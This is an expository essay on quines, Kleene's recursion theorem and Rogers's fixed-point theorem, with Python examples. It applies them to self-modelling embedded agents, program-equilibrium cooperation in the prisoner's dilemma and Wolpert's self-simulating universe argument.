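# Quines, the recursion theorem and the limits of self-modelling agents

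## What would it mean for an agent to contain a model of itself?

A self-model is a description of an agent that the agent itself holds and can compute with. The idea is exact for computer programs. Programs are text and take text as input, so a program can take any program as input, including its own text. Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Stephen Kleene worked out the main consequences in the 1930s while studying the foundations of mathematics. These consequences now matter to people who study embedded agents, which are part of the environment they act on and so have to reason about a world that includes themselves.

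Two of the best-known facts in this area seem to conflict. The first is that a program can take no input and print exactly its own source code. Such a program is called a quine, and Fenner (2024) mentions one in C that is only 80 characters long in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*. Kleene's recursion theorem extends this to any computing task by showing that some program can carry out the task with access to its own source code. The second fact, known as the undecidability of the halting problem, is that no program can correctly determine for every program and input whether that program will ever halt on that input. The existence of quines suggests that a program can contain a complete description of itself, yet the halting problem suggests that programs cannot determine even fairly basic facts about programs.

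Both facts are theorems, so the conflict must come from the wording. "Knowing a program" can mean having its text or being able to tell what the text will do. "No program can decide this for every program" is also a different claim from "no program can decide this for itself". Distinguishing these claims requires a few terms from computability theory.

### Programs, numbers and functions

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described an imaginary device with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes symbols on a tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, he meant it to define "effective procedure" precisely, roughly as a method that anyone could carry out by following fixed rules. Fenner points out that the recursion theorem also holds for C, Java, Python and Lisp, so "program" here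 can mean a program in any general-purpose language.

Logicians often treat programs as numbers. Computers do too. A computer stores the text "x+1" as the three bytes 120, 43 and 49, which, read as digits in base 256, make the number 7,875,377. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* uses prime numbers instead. It encodes the sequence 2, 0, 1 as 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, where each exponent is one more than the entry it encodes, and factorising 600 recovers the sequence. Any scheme works if a program can translate in both directions. The number or text that encodes a program is its index, and φ_e is the function that the program with index e computes. Some strings have faulty syntax and so are not programs, but Fenner adopts the convention that such a string counts as a program that runs forever on every input, which makes every string an index.

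Infinitely many programs can compute the same function. For example, padding the program "x+1" to "x+1+7−7" changes its index but not the function it computes, and the padding can continue indefinitely. An agent's self-model could therefore be a perfectly accurate description of what the agent does without containing the text of the program it runs on.

Consider a program that takes a number x and looks for the least n with n × n = x, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. On input 9 it stops at 3, but on input 10 it never stops. The function it computes is a partial computable function, one whose program may run forever on some inputs. A total computable function is one whose program halts on every input, so total functions are a special case of partial ones. We can make this program always halt by having it give up once n exceeds x and print x + 1 to signal failure. This works because we know in advance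 how far the search could need to go, but often nobody knows that. Kleene showed in 1936 that any computable function can be computed by a program with a single open-ended search, in which all the other steps are certain to finish.

A program may fail to halt, in which case its output has no value. The sign ≃ between two expressions means that either both have the same value or neither has a value.

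A universal machine is a program that takes any program's index e and an input x, and does what program e would do on x. Turing described one in his 1936 paper, and the Python interpreter is another. A program that contains another program's text can store, print or compare that text, but needs a universal machine to run it. If program e runs forever on x, so does the universal machine when it receives e and x.

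The last piece is an operation that fixes one input of a program. For example, if program i adds two numbers, we can use its text to write a new program that takes a single number y and adds three to it by running program i on 3 and y. Kleene's s-m-n theorem (named for the letters in his notation) guarantees that a program can do this rewriting in general. There is a total computable function s such that, if k = s(i, x), then φ_k(y) ≃ φ_i(x, y) for every y. Computing s only involves editing the text of program i, not running it, so the computation halts even where program i would not. The value x written into the new program can be any number, including the index of a program.

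### Five senses of "an agent models itself"

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a decision problem in which an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only money counts. The agent should obviously take the ten. Because the problem is otherwise so easy, any trouble must come from the agent's reasoning about itself.

To build the agent, which we will call Chooser, its programmer starts from a general decision program with index d. This program takes two inputs, a text w that describes a world and an observation y, such as which of the bills is on the left. It uses w to work out what each action would bring, then outputs 5 or 10. The programmer then fixes w by the s-m-n operation, which makes w part of the resulting program's text. That program is Chooser. Its index is c = s(d, w), and φ_c(y) is the bill it takes when it observes y. The world is also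 a program, which waits for Chooser's output and pays out that many dollars. Chooser should halt on every observation it can meet, because otherwise it would run forever and take neither bill.

"Chooser models itself" can mean at least five things, and every question about the limits of self-modelling concerns one or more of them.

It can mean that Chooser holds its own source code, the text c, as data. Fenner gives a small example of a program with this property and hardly any other. It reads a file, prints "That's me!" if the file matches its own source code exactly, and otherwise prints "Nope, not me". The program only has to compare two strings character by character, so it doesn't need to work out what the text does. The test is also very strict, since a padded copy of Chooser would fail it even though the copy would take the same bill on every observation.

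It can also mean that Chooser can run its own code, by passing c to a universal machine. Fenner's example is a program that computes factorials. On input 0 it outputs 1, and on any larger n it runs its own code on n − 1 and multiplies the result by n. He also sets an exercise asking what happens when a program, on input w, just runs its own code on w. Both programs run their own code, but the first gives it a smaller input and the second gives it the same input. So a claim that an agent can simulate itself should specify the input. Chooser might run c on a different observation, to find out which bill it would take if the two bills were swapped, or it might run c on the observation it is currently handling.

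In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), who are interested in self-improving systems, build a program that simulates its own source code for at most T steps, where T is fixed beforehand or computed along the way. The limit guarantees that the simulation stops, though possibly before it has produced an answer. They hold that the recursion theorem would not apply without the limit, which seems too strong. The function s can write out the text of an unlimited simulator of any program without running anything, so the function that takes programs to their simulators is total with or without the limit.

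Containing a model of itself could also mean that Chooser's model of the world includes Chooser, and therefore the model itself. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He stands outside the game, can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lacks these advantages because she is part of the environment she is trying to understand. In the two-bill problem, the world contains a table, two bills and a program that takes one of them, so a full description w would have to describe Chooser. But Chooser's index is s(d, w), which has w written into it, so w would have to describe a text that contains w.

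A program can contain its own code without appearing in a world model, as a quine does. A world model can also include the agent without its source code, for example by describing it only as "a customer who prefers larger bills". Which theorems apply depends on how much detail we require before saying that the model contains the agent. Even a
 detailed model may not identify which thing in the world the agent is. If w describes two customers who run identical code, it may contain a flawless description of Chooser and still leave open which of the two Chooser is. *Embedded Agency* mentions a proposal in which the agent keeps its introspective self-knowledge separate from its hypotheses about the universe and links the two with a "bridging hypothesis".

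The fourth meaning is self-prediction: before it acts, Chooser correctly states which bill it will take. Zhang and colleagues list "self-evaluation" among the properties of the systems they describe, meaning that a system compares its self-model's predictions with what actually happened. Self-prediction differs because the statement has to be correct before there is an outcome to compare it with.

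An agent that has to compute its conclusions one at a time can have its own code without yet having a prediction of its action. The text c and the observation y determine which bill Chooser takes, but predicting the choice still takes computation. The usual Bayesian picture of a reasoner leaves out this step because it assumes that the reasoner assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience. *Embedded Agency* points out that, under this assumption, a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should also know its own action.

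Claims of self-prediction also vary in strength. Chooser might predict its choice correctly for one observation or for all of them. The prediction might stay sealed until Chooser has chosen, or Chooser might read it while still deciding, in which case its choice can depend on the prediction. The definition doesn't specify where the prediction comes from. Chooser could get it by running c, by looking at a record of its past choices, or by some shortcut.

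Finally, Chooser might establish that its own reasoning is reliable. Suppose it acts on proofs, and takes the ten-dollar bill once it has proved that doing so brings ten dollars. Checking that one proof is routine. To plan ahead, though, Chooser would want to know that whatever it proves is true, including everything it has not proved yet. This claim covers infinitely many possible conclusions, and Chooser would have to establish it using the same reasoning that the claim is about.

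Trust of this kind is different from prediction. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone who plans a driving route to an unfamiliar city without planning every step. The driver trusts a later self to handle the rest sensibly, without knowing in detail what that self will do. This is called Vingean reflection. Conversely, if Chooser correctly predicted that it would take the five-dollar bill, that would be no evidence that Chooser reasons well.

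Some agents model themselves in several of these senses at once. In one version of the two-bill problem in *Embedded Agency*, an agent uses its own source code and the world's to search for proofs about what would follow from each of its actions. Its model of the world also contains its own code. The agent acts on its proofs, so their reliability matters. If it searches long enough, it might also prove, while still deciding, which bill it is going to take.

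## How can a program get hold of its own source code?

A program can't print its own text just by quoting all of it after a print command. The quoted text would have to include the print command and the quotation marks, so it would have to be longer than itself. Reading the file from disk would work, but programmers count that as cheating because a quine takes no input.

A quine gets round the problem by quoting only part of its text and computing the rest. This line of Python, 31 characters long, does it:

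```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The line contains two commands separated by a semicolon. The first stores the 16 characters `s=%r;print(s%%s)` under the name `s`. The second prints the value of `s%s`. When a percent sign follows a string, Python treats the string as a template and fills its gaps with the value to the right of the sign. In the template, `%r` marks a gap, which Python fills with a value written as it would appear in source code, so a string gets its quotation marks. `%%` becomes a single percent sign.

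So `s%s` fills the gap in the 16-character template with the same 16 characters in quotation marks. Python copies `s=` from the template, writes `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` in the gap, copies `;print(s`, turns `%%` into `%`, and copies `s)`. The result is the original line, character for character.

Python uses the stored text both as a template and as the data inserted into it. It treats the marks `%r` and `%%` as instructions in the template, but copies them unchanged in the inserted data. The template only has to mark where the quotation goes, not contain it, so 16 stored characters are enough to produce all 31.

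### Von Neumann's blueprint

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann faced the same problem with machines instead of texts. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he imagined a reservoir full of floating elementary machine parts, of which about a dozen kinds would be enough. He asked whether someone could assemble these parts into a machine that would then build an exact copy of itself.

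His design has three components. Automaton A builds any machine whose description it receives. Automaton B copies any description. The control mechanism C runs A to build the machine and B to copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. The three together are called D, which has a slot for a description that is still empty.

A description of D, called I, goes in the slot, and D with I inside reproduces. A reads I and builds a new D, B copies I, and C puts the copy in the new machine's slot. The description covers D and its slot but not itself, just as the Python template has a gap and doesn't spell out what goes there. Von Neumann stressed that "no vicious circle is involved". D is complete before anyone writes I, and adding I doesn't alter D.

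He compared I to a gene and B's copying to the duplication of genetic material in a dividing cell. But he noted that the comparison is limited, because a real gene probably holds only general cues, not a complete description of the organism.

If the description covers D together with some other machine F, the resulting machine builds a copy of itself and also an F. An error in the part about F changes what else gets built, but the machine can still reproduce. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, uses the term "maker-replicator" for one that is also a general-purpose manufacturer, and traces the idea to von Neumann. Programs can likewise do more than copy themselves, and Kleene had already proved that a program can carry out any computation on its own source code.

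### Kleene's theorem and its proof

Kleene published the theorem in 1938, in a short note about names for infinite ordinal numbers. According to Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, it appears there "unbilled", with its complete proof, in the last two lines of a section, and Kleene put it to use on the very next page. It says:

For every partial computable function g of two inputs, there is a program with index e such that φ_e(x) ≃ g(e, x) for every x.

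We can think of g as a task that needs a program's text, p, and an ordinary input, x. Whoever writes the instructions for g can refer to p without knowing which text it will be. The theorem guarantees that there is a program that takes only x and carries out the task using its own text as p.

The proof needs only the s-m-n function, which fixes a program's first input. We call it S to distinguish it from the Python variable s.

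Consider the function that takes p and x to g(S(p, p), x). To compute it, write p into program p as its first input, which gives the text S(p, p), and then carry out g on that text and x. Both steps are computable, so some program computes the whole function. Let q be its index. Then φ_q(p, x) ≃ g(S(p, p), x) for every p and x. Now set e = S(q, q). For every x:

- φ_e(x) ≃ φ_q(q, x), by the property of S, since e is program q with its first input fixed at q.
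- φ_q(q, x) ≃ g(S(q, q), x), by the definition of q, taking q itself as the value of p.
- g(S(q, q), x) ≃ g(e, x), because S(q, q) is e.

Together, these give φ_e(x) ≃ g(e, x), which completes the proof. S only edits text, so we can compute e without running program q, and e exists even if g runs forever on every input. In that case program e runs forever too, which is consistent with ≃.

Program q contains a general instruction to insert a copy of any text it receives into that same text. The instruction doesn't mention q, and it produces the running program only when the text it receives is q. In the quine, the template s corresponds to q, filling the gap corresponds to S, and `s%s` corresponds to S(q, q).

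Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, writes out Kleene's program e in a small programming language. It starts by storing q as a quoted constant, then computes S(q, q) from it, and only then turns to the task. The Python equivalent is:

```
s='s=%r;t=s%%s;TASK';t=s%s;TASK
```

Here TASK stands for any commands that use t. (Any percent sign in them must be doubled in the quoted copy.) When the task begins, t holds the program's complete text, including the part that computed t. Fenner makes the same point about Turing machines. No machine starts with its own description on its tape, though it is convenient to pretend that it does, so it must first obtain one during its run.

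A second proof reaches the same result by running a program on its own text, whereas Kleene writes a text into itself. Moss (2023) presents the two together in *Algebra of Self-Expression* and illustrates the second with English instructions for a person with a sheet of paper. One instruction, which he names "diag", is to add, in front of the text on the sheet, an instruction to write that text. If the sheet contains `sit`, the result is `write "sit", sit`. If it contains `diag`, the result is `write "diag", diag`. Someone who follows this last result starting with a blank sheet first writes `diag` and then applies diag to it, which produces the same instructions again, so the instructions are a quine in English.

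### Rogers's version

Hartley Rogers later proved an equivalent theorem about transformations of programs. For every total computable function f, there is an index e such that φ_e = φ_f(e). The function f turns one program's text into another's, for instance by translating, shortening or damaging it. However drastic the change, at least one program behaves exactly as it did before.

The theorem promises the same behaviour, not the same text. Let f turn any text p into a program that just prints p, by putting p in quotation marks after a print command. Applied to the 31-character quine, f gives:

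```
print("s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)")
```

This line has 40 characters. Both it and the quine print the quine, so the two programs compute the same function. Their texts must differ, because this f always returns a longer text than it receives. So f has no fixed point among texts, but the quine is a fixed point in the sense that applying f to it doesn't change what the program does.

Rogers's theorem follows from Kleene's. Given f, let g(p, x) be the result of computing f(p) and running that program on x with a universal machine. Kleene's theorem gives an e such that φ_e(x) ≃ g(e, x), and g(e, x) is by definition the result of running program f(e) on x. f has to be total because otherwise f(e) might be undefined, leaving no second program to compare with e.

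The proof of the converse is just as short. Given g with index j, let f(p) = S(j, p), which is total because S is. Rogers's theorem gives an e that computes the same function as S(j, e), so e computes g(e, x) on input x.

A fixed point can be useless, though. Suppose f edits a program so that it adds 1 to whatever number it would have returned. A program that runs forever on every input is a fixed point of f, because the edited program also runs forever, never reaching the step that adds 1. Every fixed point of f must run forever on every input, since no number equals itself plus 1.

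### Counting and recognising one's own text

With the Python pattern, a program that prints its own length takes one more command:

```
s='s=%r;t=s%%s;print(len(t))';t=s%s;print(len(t))
```

It prints 49, which is correct. In Kleene's notation, g(p, x) is the length of p.

Fenner uses a program that computes its own length to prove that no procedure can list infinitely many minimal programs. A program is minimal if no shorter program does the same thing. Suppose such a procedure existed. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program R that computes its own length, goes through the list until it reaches a program M longer than R, and then does whatever M would do. The search must succeed, because only finitely many programs are as short as R or shorter. But R does the same thing as M and is shorter, so M is not minimal, which contradicts the assumption.

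It follows that no program can find the shortest equivalent of every program. A source-code self-model may therefore be much longer than necessary, and no method can find the shortest version for all agents. We can still find it for some agents.

To get a program that recognises its own text, let g(p, x) be 1 if x = p and 0 otherwise. Kleene's theorem then gives a program e that returns 1 on input e and 0 on every other input. In Python, TASK becomes `print(int(input()==t))`, which reads a line of input and compares it with the program's own text, t. Two people working on game theory in the 1980s found a use for programs that recognise their own text.

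### A player that cooperates only with its copies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, so if they play once and cannot observe each other, both should defect, and each ends up with 1 point.

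Now suppose that each person submits a program to play for them, and that each program receives the other's source code before choosing. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It is the self-recogniser with different outputs:

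```
s='s=%r;t=s%%s;print("C" if input()==t else "D")';t=s%s;print("C" if input()==t else "D")
```

Two copies of this line cooperate and earn 2 points each. If one person submits any other text, the opposing CliqueBot defects, which leaves that person at most 1 point. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its program alone. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) credits the idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, with later versions by Rubinstein and Tennenholtz.

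In 2004 Tennenholtz went further, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) recounts. Using programs that compare texts, he showed that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs in which each player gets more than an opponent could hold them to. So exact self-recognition is enough for cooperation in a very wide range of games, provided everyone submits the agreed program.

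The proviso is serious. If we rename the variable t to u in all four places in the CliqueBot above, we get another CliqueBot, which cooperates with copies of itself. But when the two versions meet, both defect because their texts differ. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a slightly different CliqueBot from another community of programmers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for refusing to cooperate with an agent that differs only in formatting or programming language.

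The renamed version isn't strictly equivalent to the original, since each cooperates when given a different text. A strictly equivalent version, made by adding a comment to the end of the original line, does even worse. Python ignores the comment and the stored template doesn't include it, so t still holds the original text, and the commented program gives the same output as the original on every input. When the two play each other, the commented program is given the original's text, which matches t, so it cooperates. The original is given a text with the extra comment, which doesn't match, so it defects. The commented program gets 0 points and the original gets 3.

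Two copies of the commented program don't cooperate with each other either, because neither text matches t. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable, but the commented program is not, even though it computes the same function. How well a program does in this game therefore depends on its text as well as on the function it computes.

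One repair is to give each player a list of acceptable texts. Two players would then have to contain each other's texts as well as their own. Fenner's double recursion theorem shows that this is possible, since for any two tasks there are two programs, one for each task, that can both use both texts. So the version with t and the version with u could have counterparts that each cooperate with either. Barasz and colleagues consider a list of this kind and find it brittle, because someone has to decide in advance which programs belong on it and include only those that will cooperate in return.

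A player might also run the opponent's program to see what it does. The player needs its own text for this, because the opponent's program takes that text as input. If both players do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a player that avoids this by cooperating with some small probability and simulating the opponent the rest of the time. If the probability is one in ten, a chain of such players simulating each other is ten programs deep on average. The last player cooperates without running a simulation, and each player above it then cooperates too. Barasz and colleagues build players that cooperate when they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

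### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The recursion theorem holds for every acceptable programming language. Jones, following Rogers, calls a language acceptable if its programs compute exactly the partial computable functions, it has a universal machine, and it has a program that computes S. Turing machines and all the usual programming languages qualify.

Kleene's proof needs only S and a program for the function that takes p and x to g(S(p, p), x). It doesn't use a universal machine. Jones carries out the construction in TINY, a language with no loops or tests, so each program finishes in a fixed number of steps. TINY is too weak to contain an interpreter for its own programs, but a TINY program can still assemble its complete source code. A program therefore needs a much less powerful language to obtain its own code than to run it.

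Running it can also be slow. The earlier factorial program uses a universal machine to run its own code on n − 1. That copy does the same on n − 2, so the interpreter ends up interpreting itself, n levels deep. Jones reports that Amtoft and colleagues found the time growing exponentially with n, rather than in proportion to n as one would expect. They fixed this by adding a symbol to the language that stands for the current program's text, and by letting programs call the interpreter that was already running them. The time then grew in proportion to n, though with considerable overhead.

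The computer scientist John Case has studied the uses of this kind of self-knowledge. His *Machine Self-Reference* describes a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror and a writing board. The robot can see its whole mechanism in the mirror and copy the design onto the board, correcting for the reversal. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot doesn't need to contain an infinite series of nested models. It then does "whatever was built into it" with the design, which could be anything an algorithm can do.

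Case treats self-reference as a control structure, a way of organising a program comparable to "if … then … else". *Machine Self-Reference* cites a result by his student Jim Royer that neither structure can be built from the other, but that the two together are enough to build every control structure. On this account, access to its own code gives a program something that branching doesn't, but the program still needs branching to make its decisions depend on what the code contains.

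The theorem supplies e wherever the task requires it, but doesn't guarantee that the task will succeed. Consider the program that, on any input, runs its own code on the same input. Here g(p, x) ≃ φ_p(x), so Kleene's equation becomes φ_e(x) ≃ φ_e(x), which is true of every program and so doesn't determine what this one does. For that, we have to look at the program that the proof constructs. Suppose it halted on x after n steps. It would spend some of those steps obtaining its own text and the rest simulating its run on x, so the simulated run would have to finish in fewer than n steps. But the simulated run is the same program on the same input, so it takes exactly n steps. The program therefore never halts. If Chooser, the agent that picks between two bills, tried to find out its choice by simulating itself like this, it would never take either bill, even though it had its complete source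 code.

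## Can a world model contain the agent that holds it?

Even with its own source code, Chooser lacks a model of its world, and a complete model would have to include Chooser. There are two common objections to the idea that a model could include the agent that holds it.

One obstacle is size. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent, Emmy, who must be smaller than the environment that contains her, and conclude that she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. This is a problem for the standard account of learning, in which a Bayesian reasoner starts with a large collection of possible environments and discards those that conflict with its observations. Emmy can't store even one hypothesis that is right in every detail, so her collection doesn't include the true universe, and some theoretical guarantees about Bayesian learning no longer apply to her.

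The other objection is a regress. A floor plan that lies in a room and shows everything in it would have to show itself, and that image would have to show a smaller plan, and so on without end. Chooser's world description, w, raises the same difficulty because it is part of Chooser's text.

Both objections rely on the idea that a model is like a scale drawing, with a separate mark for each thing in the world, but a program can be a model without such marks. The 18 characters `lambda r,c:(r+c)%2` give the colour, 0 or 1, of any square on an infinite chessboard, even though a list of all the colours would never end.

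### A model printed in the world it describes

A rule can also cover the place where someone has written the rule. Here is a program built on the pattern from Kleene's proof:

```
s='s=%r;t=s%%s;i=int(input());print(t[i:i+1] or 0)';t=s%s;i=int(input());print(t[i:i+1] or 0)
```

The program assembles its own text, which has 93 characters, in the variable `t`. It then reads a number i and prints the character at position i of that text, counting from 0, or prints 0 if i is past the end. This makes it an exact model of an endless strip of cells in which the first 93 cells hold the program and all the others hold 0. For cell 0 it prints `s`, and for cell 5,000,000 it prints 0.

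The model lies on the strip, which is infinitely larger than the model. The program computes its own text to answer questions about cells 0 to 92, so it doesn't need a second, smaller copy of itself and there is no regress.

Chooser's world description works the same way. Chooser's text is S(d, w), the decision program d with w written into it. When the program S(d, p) observes y at the table, it picks a bill and the world pays out that many dollars. Let g(p, y) be this outcome. Since g is computable, Kleene's theorem gives a w such that φ_w(y) ≃ g(w, y) for every y. So w is a finite program for a world in which Chooser, S(d, w), picks a bill.

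Chooser has w but can't use it for everything. If Chooser observes y and runs w on y to see what will happen, then w runs Chooser on y, which runs w on y again, and Chooser never takes a bill. Other uses are harmless, such as searching the text of w for the number of bills on the table.

The size objection survives in a weaker form. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill 1,000 cells with zeros and ones, but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one filling in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description that short. The strip was easy to describe because almost all of it is zeros. Emmy could hold an exact model of her world only if the world, including its starting state, were regular enough to compress into part of her head. Most conceivable worlds are not that regular, so Demski and Garrabrant's conclusion is a good working assumption, though not a logical truth about every world that contains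 its modeller.

### Wentworth's machine

The strip never changes, and nothing on it computes. In *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, John Wentworth describes a world that contains a working computer and argues that a world model that contains its holder is "actually not difficult to write down".

Wentworth's computer is a Turing machine, with a tape and a head that reads and writes on it, plus three channels that each carry a fixed number of bits at every step. One channel brings in data, one carries output and one supplies random bits. An ordinary Turing machine receives all its input at the start and can compute for any length of time before it answers. Wentworth's machine receives new data and produces some output at every step, much as a processor or a brain does, so it has limited time to compute before it must act.

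The model is a short set of rules about probabilities:

- The head's state depends on its previous state, the symbol it has just read, and the current input and random bits.
- The content of each cell depends on its previous content and, for the one cell under the head, also on the head's state.
- The output depends on the head's state.

The rules also specify the starting state of the head and the tape, which is blank outside a finite stretch. Multiplying the probabilities for every step and cell gives the probability of the machine's whole history. A history goes on forever, but its description is finite because the same few rules apply at every step. Wentworth can also attach a model of the machine's surroundings to supply the inputs. The calculation is not circular as long as each input depends only on earlier outputs.

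The machine then has to store this model. Wentworth puts the rules on the starting tape, but the rules include a description of the starting tape, which now contains the rules. He solves this by quining, which lets the stored rules leave a gap where the description of the tape belongs.

The machine uses lazy evaluation, computing a value only when a question requires it, so it never expands the whole model. For example, to find the content of cell 7 at step 50, it needs the content of that cell and the head's position and state at step 49. Those depend on values from step 48, and so on back to the start. The head moves at most one cell per step, so only finitely many cells can matter.

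For Wentworth, then, the central problem is the queries, meaning the questions a reasoner puts to the model, rather than representing the world. Some queries have no answer. Suppose a machine outputs 00 until it finishes a computation, and then 10 to report a zero or 11 to report a one. It is programmed to find its own first output other than 00, work out whether 10 or 11 is less likely, and output that one. The computation may never finish, and if it doesn't, there is no first report to ask about. An outside observer with unlimited computing power would also find that the question has no answer, so the fault is in the query rather than in the model or the machine.

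A query about a specific variable, such as the output at step 50, always has an answer, but finding it may take too long. If the machine receives one random bit per step, there are 2⁵⁰ possible sequences in 50 steps, about a million billion. A program that calculated the exact probability of an output by trying every sequence would have to simulate that many runs, though a better method might need far fewer. Even with no random bits, a machine that simulates its own first 1,000 steps one by one will finish after step 1,000.

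An agent doesn't need to be able to answer every query. Wentworth thinks which queries matter depends on how the agent makes decisions, and he leaves open what they are. The agent must at least be able to take new data into account, which it can also do lazily, by storing the data and looking them up when a query makes them relevant. It must also be able to work out which action is best before it has to act.

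This answers the regress objection for a computer that acts and learns. It answers the size objection only for the computer itself, because Wentworth assumes that someone can supply a compact model of the surroundings. A Turing machine is easy to describe because it has few rules, but surroundings such as a city might be hard to describe compactly.

### Wolpert's self-simulating universe

According to the simulation hypothesis, our universe is a program running on somebody's computer. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, argues that the computer could be our own. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2025) derives this possibility from Kleene's theorem. *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) gives the definitions and the proof in detail.

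A universe, in his sense, consists of a computer and its environment. It changes in discrete steps, and its starting state fixes everything that follows. It may be an isolated region of a larger universe, described coarsely. Wolpert makes two assumptions about it:

- A program can compute the state of the universe at any later step from its starting state. This is his version of the physical Church–Turing thesis.
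- The computer can run any program. In the form that the proof uses, the computer starts with the program in its memory and reads the data from the environment before the run. Wolpert calls this the reverse thesis.

He asks what is logically possible, and doesn't claim that our universe satisfies either assumption. He notes that cosmology may rule out the second.

A universe that satisfies the second assumption can simulate any universe that satisfies the first, since its computer only has to run the right program. An obstacle to a universe simulating itself is that the simulation needs the computer's starting state, which includes the simulation program, so the program would need a description of itself.

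Kleene's theorem removes the obstacle. Fix a number of steps, D. Let g(p, x) be the state of the whole universe at step D if the computer starts with program p and the environment starts in state x. By the first assumption, g is computable and defined for every p and x, so the theorem gives a program e such that φ_e(x) = g(e, x) for every x. By the second assumption, if the computer starts with e and the environment starts in state x, the computer will eventually halt and output the state of the whole universe at step D, including the state of the computer itself. A different D generally requires a different program.

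Wolpert illustrates this with a laptop whose memory can grow without limit. Its owner loads the program, enters the state of everything outside the laptop, including herself, and then isolates the laptop and lets it run.

The computer always produces the answer after step D. If it had halted by then, its memory at step D would consist of the answer. But the answer describes both the environment and that memory, so it would have to contain a complete copy of itself and something else, which no finite text that writes out both parts can do. The size objection is therefore correct about the present state of the universe, although the computer can hold a full description of a past one.

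This delay also ends the regress. A program that simulates its own run to the end never halts, but e simulates only the first D steps of a run that takes longer than D. Within those steps, the simulated computer may begin simulating another, which runs for even fewer steps. The number of steps is a whole number that shrinks at every level, so a step-by-step simulation that halts contains only finitely many copies, although Wolpert writes of an "infinite regress of copies of you", nested like Russian dolls.

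Wolpert's definition of simulation requires the right final state but doesn't require the computer to pass through the states in between. He describes a program that meets this definition by copying the starting state of the environment onto its tape and then counting until step D. Because the program only counts, the computer's state at step D is obvious in advance. After step D, the program computes what the environment was like at that step and writes this at the end of the tape, which then correctly describes the whole universe at step D. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating. He also considers a worse form, in which the computer reads the state of the environment at step D and copies it, and he excludes this by cutting the computer off from the environment early in the run.

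He then adapts the counting program so that it stays busy. The new program works in rounds, and at the end of each round its tape describes the universe as it was at the end of the previous one. The program never erases anything, so it doesn't have to copy the earlier contents of the tape. It only adds the state of the head and the environment, which makes the tape longer with every round.

Wolpert assumes an environment with finitely many states and a computer whose memory can grow without limit. Emmy, by contrast, is a small part of a large environment. His theorem therefore answers the regress objection but avoids the size objection.

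Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem. If some computable functions have a property and others don't, then by this theorem no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property. It follows, for example, that no program can decide for every universe whether that universe can simulate itself, or whether its ability to do so fails beyond some number of steps. Wolpert infers that we can never be sure we don't live in a universe where this ability eventually fails, and where the simulated and simulating versions of us will one day diverge.

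This inference is too strong. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all universes, but the answer for a particular universe may still be easy to prove. Wolpert himself proves that every universe satisfying his two assumptions can simulate itself for any number of steps. His claim that no program can decide which universes a given universe can simulate has a similar problem. A universe that satisfies the second assumption can simulate every computable universe, and the undecidable part is whether a text describes a computable universe.

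### Energy, memory and Gödel

Several people have argued that a universe can't be simulated from within, or that ours can't be a simulation at all. Wolpert discusses an argument from a 2016 blog post by the physicist Sean Carroll that each simulated universe must have less computing power than the one running it, so after finitely many levels a universe would be too weak to simulate anything. Wolpert replies that self-simulation disproves the premise, because the simulated universe is the same as the one simulating it.

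Whether the reply works depends on what "power" means. If it means the functions a computer can compute given unlimited time and memory, Wolpert is right that no power need be lost from one level to the next. If it means the number of steps or the amount of memory available, each level of a step-by-step simulation has less than the one above. Carroll's conclusion could therefore still hold in a universe with limited resources.

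The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues from such limits in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025). He starts from the link between information and energy and concludes that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a blog post by people who published a reply to him, accepts that he has shown that a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one. It objects that this does not affect the basic premise of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2003 paper made the hypothesis well known.

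If we are in a simulation, the computer running it might be in a universe with different physics, so the energy limits in our universe may not count against the simulation hypothesis. But a computer simulating the universe that contains it is bound by that universe's physics, so energy limits do matter there. These limits have nothing to do with self-reference, because a computer without the energy to simulate its own universe couldn't simulate a different universe of the same size and complexity either.

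Faizal, Krauss, Shabir and Marino argued in 2025 that Gödel's theorem rules out a simulated universe. Gödel showed that if a consistent theory includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, then the theory can neither prove nor refute some statements about numbers. But a simulator only has to compute one state after another, which it can do without proving statements.

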